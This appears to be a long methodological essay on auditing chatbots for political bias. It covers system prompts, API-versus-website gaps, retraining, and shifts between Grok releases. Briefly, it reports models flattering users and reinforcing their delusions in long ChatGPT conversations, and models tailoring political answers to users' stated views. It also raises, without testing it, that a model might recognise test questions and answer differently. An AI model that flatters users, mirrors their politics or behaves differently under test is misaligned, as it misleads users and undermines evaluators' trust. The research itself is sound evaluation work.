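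Averaging the two scores makes sense for someone who values them equally. If sentiment consistency gets a weight of *w* and helpfulness consistency gets the rest, the passage changes the combined score by

11.5*w* − 11.9(1 − *w*)

This is zero when *w* is about 0.51, so equal weighting happens to make the prompt's effect nearly disappear. With a weight of 0.7 on sentiment, the passage improves the combined score by 4.5 points.

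The overall scores also combine wordings that produced very different results. Without the passage, Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when asked to argue for a position, but 38.9% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something is. Phan and colleagues report the passage's effect only for all five wordings together, so it may have been much stronger for some kinds of request.

The scores also depend on the grader. Without the passage, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% for helpfulness when GPT-5.5 graded it and 45.1% when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. The change in the score is probably more reliable than the scores themselves, because GPT-5.5 graded the answers both with and without the passage.

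In the condition that Phan and colleagues label "Web Interface", they tested Opus 4.7 on the API, not on claude.ai. They used only the political passage of the system prompt and changed "Claude should" to "You should" throughout. The full prompt contains much more, including the product information in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, the Indonesian edition of its documentation. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, deployed models also run with additional monitoring. The passage's effect on the website may therefore have been larger or smaller than in the experiment.

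### Prompting compared with retraining

Phan and colleagues also tried changing the weights. They retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. For open-ended questions, they multiplied a score for balance by a score for substance. A balanced answer that reached a conclusion scored 4 × 3 = 12, a balanced answer that avoided taking a position scored 4 × 1 = 4, and an empty answer scored 0.

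| Qwen3-14B | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Average of the two | 36.3% | 78.3% |

Retraining raised both scores, whereas the passage raised one and lowered the other. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove this kind of bias. But they compare prompting Claude with retraining Qwen. Anthropic wrote its passage for its own purposes, while the retraining rewarded qualities very close to those the test measures. A prompt written with the grading instructions in mind might do considerably better.

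A fairer comparison would give Qwen the passage both before and after retraining, which would complete the four combinations of weights and prompt. This would be easy because the weights are public and Phan and colleagues had already reworded the passage to suit any model.

The retraining was intended to make Qwen treat the two sides more consistently, but it also moved the model's policy preferences towards the right. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of policy proposals and used its choices to place it on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0. If a company retrained a deployed assistant in the same way, outsiders could measure a real shift to the right and wrongly conclude that the company meant to make the assistant more conservative.

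### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

The test that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 5 and 5.5 dates from November 2025, when Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models. An answer pair counts as even-handed if the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Anthropic gave system prompts to some models and not to others:

| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness |
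|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic included system prompts where they were publicly available, so the table mixes prompted and unprompted models. The company acknowledges that configuration could affect the results and that system prompts "can appreciably influence model even-handedness". But it gives no scores for Claude without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the five-point difference between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 comes from Anthropic's instructions. The effect could be large enough to matter, since Sonnet 5 later scored 9.5 points higher on claude.ai than on the API.

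The results for acknowledging opposing views suggest that the prompts did matter. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. The four models with system prompts therefore had the four highest scores. If prompts made no difference and the ranking were random, this would happen one time in 15. That is weak evidence, especially as two of the four are Claude models with similar training.

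Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, even with its system prompt. Anthropic presumably used the prompt that Meta suggested to developers, which tells the model not to refuse political prompts. If so, that instruction may have reduced refusals but didn't eliminate them.

Anthropic has also trained Claude towards the behaviour the prompt requests. Since early 2024, it has rewarded models for traits such as discussing politics without taking sides. The prompt may therefore add little to Claude's score, even if it would have a large effect on a model without that training.

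Comparisons between releases can also mislead when the models had different instructions. Opus 4.1 scored 95% on Anthropic's test with the claude.ai prompt, while Opus 4.7 scored 90% when Phan and colleagues ran the test, apparently without a system prompt. The lower score may therefore reflect the missing prompt rather than a change in the model. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, but this is evidence of a change in the weights only if both models had the same instructions.

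The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked such pairs down. The two scores in the test by Phan and colleagues also differ because of evasive answers, so an instruction that made a model more cautious could look better or worse depending on the grader.

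### The same questions on the API and the website

Adding a prompt through the API shows how the prompt affects the model, but checking whether the result matches what users get also requires testing the website. Wang and colleagues of Stanford University did this in a September 2026 study of seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash at two settings.

The researchers used nine benchmarks and collected the answers between 6 March and 24 May 2026. Their software opened a new chat on each website and sent the same question to the websites and the APIs within seconds, so an update between the two measurements is unlikely to explain any difference. They turned off memory, and for ChatGPT and Claude they also turned off search and other tools. Gemini had no switch for search, so they asked it not to search. They asked each system every question through both the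 website and the API, five times through each, and spread the runs across several accounts.

All seven systems scored higher through the API than on their websites, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. They were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the website.

Differences of this size can reverse a comparison between models. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant on the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone using the API scores to choose the less biased version of ChatGPT would have picked the wrong one.

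Wang and colleagues could add circulated prompts to the API queries for five of the systems, but doing so only reduced the average gap (ignoring its direction) from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These averages are higher than those calculated from the study's table, where the 45 gaps average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The researchers may have averaged the gaps run by run, which would include more random variation. Either way, the prompts did not bring the API closer to the websites overall.

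But the prompts did affect the answers. In the same table, adding them changed the API's scores by 3.8 points on average, as much as the gap between the API and the website that they did not close. The API's score moved closer to the website's in 28 of the 45 pairings and further away in 17.

The clearest example is AITA, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a reversed version, in which the person asking is the one at fault. The score is the share of pairs in which the model avoids siding with the person asking both times:

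| System | API | API with circulated prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Average | 78.9% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The prompts explain the difference between API and website scores for only one of the five systems, GPT 5.4 Thinking. The prompt moved Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 Instant away from their websites' scores, hardly affected Sonnet 4.6, and moved Gemini much too far. These errors happen to cancel out in the averages, which makes the prompts appear to explain the whole difference. Averaging was also misleading for Claude Opus 4.7, where it hid a real effect of the prompt.

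The prompts did better at reproducing the websites' consistency. Adding them reduced agreement between repeated API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the remaining difference from the websites was too small to distinguish from chance. Testing the API without a prompt may therefore understate how much the product's answers vary, so someone who uses API results to choose the number of repetitions for a political test may need more on the website.

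The main weakness of the prompt test is that it relied on circulated copies of the prompts, at least one of which seems to have differed substantially from the real one. On a test of completing everyday scenarios, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% on the API and 91.3% on the website, but 63.0% on the API with the circulated prompt. If ChatGPT used that prompt, another part of the product must have made up for the 25-point loss.

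The weights may also have differed. Wang and colleagues used documentation and the names on each website to match it to the closest API model, but they could not verify that the checkpoints were the same. They found evidence against some other explanations. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and accounts with the same subscription got similar scores.

The results also may not carry over to political opinions, which none of the nine benchmarks covered. Anthropic's even-handedness passage, for example, should not affect answers to maths problems.

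### Long conversations with ChatGPT

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with its API over longer conversations. Some of the study's 14 opening messages concerned conspiracy theories about vaccines and weather control, though it included no political questionnaire. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. They graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

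GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour on the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the two API models, `chatgpt-4o-latest` and `gpt-5-chat-latest`, as the ones for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour, so testers had good reason to expect the API results to closely match the website's.

Because the differences go in opposite directions, it is hard to correct API results with a simple rule, such as assuming that the website is always safer. The cause of the differences is also unclear, because Kirgis and colleagues did not vary the system prompt. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations. The simulated user responds to what the assistant writes, so a chance difference in an early reply can grow over the next 19 turns.

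Kirgis and colleagues also found that results from the API could change. An earlier test of `gpt-5-chat-latest`, in mid-August 2025, found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By early October, using the same 14 opening messages and the same AI grader, they found a difference of similar size in the opposite direction. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the testing procedure is a less likely explanation.

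The change could plausibly have come from new weights behind the "latest" name, though OpenAI could also have added hidden instructions. Either way, someone who compared the website in August with the API in October could have attributed a difference to ChatGPT's prompt when the API model had changed between those months.

### What a gap between the API and the app can show

In *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh argue that audits usually examine either the bare model or the finished application, and that few examine the serving layers between them. They call these layers a "missing middle," and the studies above struggle to test them.

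Wang and colleagues cite *Position is Power* (2025), by Neumann, Elisabeth Kirsten and others, as evidence that system prompts can alter bias relative to user prompts. Pasting a system prompt into an ordinary message may therefore not reproduce its effect. This is a particular problem on a chatbot's website, where the user's message is often the only place a tester can put it.

If a tester has the API's score with and without the prompt, the gap between the website and the API splits into two parts:

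website − API = (API with prompt − API) + (website − API with prompt)

On AITA, the gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking is −9.2. The prompt accounts for −11.4, slightly more than the whole gap, which leaves a remainder of +2.2. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is −11.1, but the prompt moved the score in the opposite direction, by +8.8, which leaves a remainder of −19.9. The remainder can come from serving layers, different weights or mistakes in the copy of the prompt, and the calculation can't separate these.

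A gap between the API's answers and the app's is therefore weak evidence about the prompt's effect until someone tests the API with the prompt added. Even if little of the gap then remains, that could be a coincidence, as the AITA averages show, so the answers should also match for individual models and subjects. A large remaining gap is strong evidence that the prompt wasn't the cause only if the tester has the exact text that the product used.

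The company can identify why answers differ more reliably than an outsider because it knows the system prompt's text and can switch other layers, such as filters, on and off. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than on the API without a system prompt, and attributes the difference to the safety instructions in claude.ai's prompt. This is probably right, but an outsider who saw only the two sets of answers could not rule out that a filter caused the difference.

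This means the difference between unprompted Grok and the public bot did not by itself show that xAI's prompt caused the slant. Replaying the published prompts on the API gave stronger evidence.

A constant gap matters less when the aim is to explain a change. Suppose a website scores 60 and the API 64 in May, and in July they score 55 and 64. The original four-point gap does not affect the five-point fall, which happened only on the website. Side-by-side monitoring relies on this kind of comparison over time, and the reversal in `gpt-5-chat-latest` shows why testers have to keep measuring both the website and the API.

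No study here combines all three things needed to test the prompt explanation for a political difference:

| Test | Political questions | Prompt added to the API | Live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Part of the published prompt | No |
| Anthropic in November 2025 | Yes | For four of six models, with no unprompted comparison | Apparently not |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Circulated copies | Yes |
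| Kirgis and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's later figures for Sonnet 5 and 5.5 cover political questions on both the API and claude.ai, but not on the API with the system prompt added. Most of this work also omits search, which is most likely to affect answers to questions about current politics. Wang and colleagues turned search off where they could, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes it because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

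The missing test would take fairly little work for Claude. A tester could put the 2,000 questions from Phan and colleagues to claude.ai, to the API with the full published prompt, and to the API without it. At Wang and colleagues' self-imposed limit of 150 questions every three hours, one run through the website would take about 40 hours. The tester would need to turn search off, because Anthropic's published prompt is for chats without it. If the prompted API matched the website on most subjects, and not just on average, the system prompt would be a good explanation for the difference.

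## 2026: political differences between Grok releases

A new Grok release can change both the weights and the system prompt, but testing releases through the API leaves out the consumer prompt. Timoneda compared Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 this way, as a small part of a large experiment on how assistants treat users with different politics.

The main experiment consists of 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three open-weight models. Timoneda preregistered it, publishing the plan before collecting the data. A script played the user, who revealed a randomly assigned political identity over seven messages. On abortion, the identities ranged from strongly conservative ("completely illegal, no exceptions") to strongly liberal ("legal, full stop"). The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

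Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A system *accommodates* users if its answers move towards their views.

GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its abortion answers and accommodated users across the political range. Google's Gemma 4 never took one. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of those to everyone else. Grok 4.3 declined 85% of the time. All six models accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows they can, and Timoneda attributes restraint on abortion to developers' choices.

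Timoneda assigned the identities at random, so differences in the answers users received within one release must come from what the users revealed or from chance. Random assignment does not help explain a difference between two releases.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

Timoneda had saved 250 abortion conversations with Grok 3 from early February 2026, which used the same script. The comparison sets them against 250 conversations with Grok 4.3 from July, with GPT-5.5 as the only judge. Each identity has 150 answers per release, three from each of 50 conversations:

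| User | Grok 3 took a position | Average score | Grok 4.3 took a position | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | None | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Timoneda concludes that Grok 3 accommodated both sides and that Grok 4.3 accommodates only conservatives. The clearest evidence is that the answers to strongly liberal users fell by almost five points. Grok also took a position more often when answering conservatives, in 74 of 300 answers in July compared with 22 of 300 in February, while the number for liberals fell from 78 to 66.

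The answers to moderate users fit this conclusion less well. In the script, moderate liberals want abortion to be legal with clear limits, which is roughly a 5 on Timoneda's scale. Both releases gave them answers averaging 5.05, so Grok 4.3 apparently still agreed with them. Moderate conservatives want more restrictions but no ban, which is a 3 or 4. Grok 3's answers to them were further right than that, and Grok 4.3's moved left to 3.58. The newer release therefore stopped agreeing with strong liberals and took positions with conservatives more often, rather than simply shifting everyone's answers to the right.

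The evidence that Grok 3 accommodated conservatives is thin because it rests on 22 answers, all given after the user had pressed twice. The choice of judge matters less, since when Claude Opus 4.8 also scored the July answers, the average for strongly liberal users was 4.05 instead of 4.41, a small difference compared with a fall of nearly five points.

The February archive covers only abortion, and users revealed something about themselves in every conversation. In July, Grok 4.3 also gave climate sceptics weaker answers on climate change than it gave other users. When strongly anti-abortion users asked whether people should have free access to guns, 35% of the positions it took were a bare "Yes", an answer it never gave to liberals. Timoneda has no earlier answers on climate change or guns to compare, so Grok 3 may have behaved the same way.

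### Why the average barely moved

If refusals count as 5, the midpoint, Grok's average on abortion fell from 5.10 to 4.72. Someone who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that little had changed.

Here is an invented example of how this happens. An audit has ten liberal users and ten conservative ones, and each release takes a position with only two of each:

| | Old release | New release |
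|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 answers to liberals | 9 | 5 |
| Score of 2 answers to conservatives | 1 | 1 |
| Score given to 16 refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Average of all 20 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The answers to liberals moved four points, but the average moved only 0.4 because most of the answers in it are refusals. If the new release had given the conservatives a 5 as well, the average would have stayed at 5.0, even though the system no longer accommodated anyone.

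In the real data, the average position Grok took falls from 5.74 to 3.58 when refusals are left out. But that exaggerates the change in what Grok told any given user, because conservatives received 22% of Grok 3's positions and 49% of Grok 4.3's. If the four identities that both releases answered are weighted equally, the average falls from 4.05 to 3.47. The same 500 conversations can show a fall of 0.4, 0.6 or 2.2 points, depending on how the tester averages them.

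### Were the weights responsible?

Timoneda accessed both releases through xAI's API. The paper describes the input at each turn as the conversation so far and doesn't mention a system prompt, so Timoneda probably didn't send one. If so, the study tested something closer to the bare models than to the Grok that people use on X, although Timoneda presents it as an audit of deployed systems.

By June, xAI was sending requests for Grok 3 to Grok 4.3. If Timoneda had waited until then to collect the first set of conversations, both sets would have come from the same weights.

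With the same script and no consumer prompt, differences in training are the leading explanation for the change. Several others remain possible:

- If xAI adds hidden text to API queries, that text may differ between releases.
- The default settings may differ. xAI's redirect turns reasoning off for Grok 3 requests, which suggests that Grok 3 normally answered without it. Grok 4.3 may have reasoned before answering in July.
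- xAI may have changed a filter or other software in the five months between the tests. Timoneda gives a dated snapshot for GPT-5.5 but only a release name for Grok 4.3.

A tester could run the script on Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched on and off to check its effect. The hidden text is harder to rule out as a cause, because only xAI knows what it contains.

Even if training explains the whole difference, the change needn't have happened between February and July 2026, which are only the dates of the tests. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and xAI released Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 before Grok 4.3. The change could have come with any release after Grok 3, or in stages.

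Timoneda writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why", and that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident through other training decisions. The direction of the change fits Musk's public statements, but that is weak evidence of intent, particularly as the answers to moderate conservatives moved the other way.

### Musk's promotion of Grok 4.20

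In late February 2026, as xAI was rolling out a test version of Grok 4.20, Musk wrote that it was "BASED", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes the screenshots that Musk posted. In them, Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist, while the other three would not answer yes or no.

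Each screenshot shows a single reply, chosen by someone promoting the product. If the replies came from the consumer app, the app's system prompt may have shaped them. xAI's public archive had no Grok 4.20 prompt for outsiders to test. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "engineered to pursue maximum truth", which could describe training, prompting or both.

Musk boasted that Grok doesn't "equivocate". That is hard to reconcile with Timoneda's results for the next release, Grok 4.3, which declined to take a position on abortion 85% of the time. The consumer prompt may make Grok more forthright than it is on the API. Grok 4.20 may also have been more forthright than its successor, or Musk may have picked unusual examples.

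### The Washington Post's audit

In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test of six models on political questions. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
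| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The audit is good evidence that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than its competitors, but almost no evidence for the claim, reported by several outlets, that even Grok leaned left overall. The audit probably used 30 questions, since its percentages fit that number and a later replication refers to 180 labels for the six models, or 30 each. Grok would then have given 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones. If each of those 22 answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 83% of the time.

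The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, which matches Musk's position, and infers that someone deliberately intervened on at least some topics. This is plausible, but Grok gave about ten right-leaning answers, so it isn't surprising that one of them is on a subject Musk cares about.

The Post appears to have tested the models through their APIs. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports this directly, and the replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, quotes a system prompt that the Post wrote. The prompt told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a 9th grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. So the Post tested Grok with its own instructions instead of xAI's consumer instructions.

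The Post and Timoneda tested Grok 4.3 through the API within weeks of each other. The Post found one-sided answers to most questions, split almost evenly between left and right. Timoneda found that Grok usually declined to take a position, and that the positions it did take were mostly conservative. Neither result requires a change in the weights to explain it. Timoneda asked about abortion after a long conversation, and counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. The Post covered many subjects, limited answers to 30 words, and counted arguments. If the two audits had tested different releases, someone could easily have mistaken the disagreement for an effect of retraining.

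### How wording can make audits disagree

The replication of the Post's test shows how much the instructions mattered for two of the models. It removed them in stages:

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

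Questions were "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. An example is whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

Removing the system prompt lowered GPT-5.5's figure by 46 points, although none of its instructions mentioned politics. The word limit's effect is easy to understand, since 30 words leave little room for a second argument. When the replication tested the other sentences separately, the instruction not to title the essay seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

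These figures don't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under a stricter standard, which considered the evidence, framing and conclusions of each answer, 67.4% of its responses to the remaining questions were at least somewhat left of centre. The replication left out Grok, so nobody knows whether Grok's 12-to-10 split would hold without the word limit.

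The wording of the questions can have a similar effect. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two common ways of writing test questions. One uses templates, which are fixed sentences such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" that the tester completes with phrases about different subjects. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete questions, using real users' questions as examples. Each set contained 2,700 prompts about immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts.

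For the same model, subject and user stance, the two sets produced systematically different estimates of the model's politics. The gap was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral. In those cases, the templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction the inserted phrase suggested. An audit could therefore attribute to the model a lean that came partly from the audit's questions.

The answers to the AI-written questions are probably closer to what users see. Human judges ranked those questions about as likely as real ones to have come from a person, and ranked the templates lower. AI judges distinguished the templates even more sharply. A model may therefore recognise a template as a test and answer differently, although Chalkidis did not test this.

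A tester comparing two releases should at least use the same questions and scoring for both, as Timoneda did. This may not be enough, because a newer model could be better at recognising tests, and the same template would then affect the two releases differently. If a shift appears with natural questions as well as templates, the wording is much less likely to explain it.

### Releases after Grok 4.3

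xAI has since released more models, now under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), dated 12 August, describes several changes to training. Grok 4.6 had a longer supplementary training run than Grok 4.5, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Grok 4.5 also generated many of the fine-tuning examples, on subjects such as science, software and office work.

Any of these stages could change political answers, even though xAI was mainly trying to improve coding and long tasks. Using one release to write training examples for the next could also pass on political tendencies that nobody chose to keep. If Grok 4.6 answers abortion questions differently, the change might have little to do with politics at xAI.

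Neither Timoneda nor the Post tested Grok 4.5 or 4.6. Some other audits are too broad to help explain a change between releases. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Either new weights or the prompt edits of 2025 could explain that change. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on a Forum AI study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Because that figure combines three kinds of failure, it could rise after an update that affected only the choice of sources.

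A better test would run Timoneda's script on Grok 4.3 and a newer release on the same day, each with and without the same fixed system prompt. This would have to happen before xAI retires Grok 4.3. The next release, Grok 4.8, was reportedly in beta testing at the end of November 2026, but Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) noted that it had no public model ID, so outside testers couldn't request it through the API.
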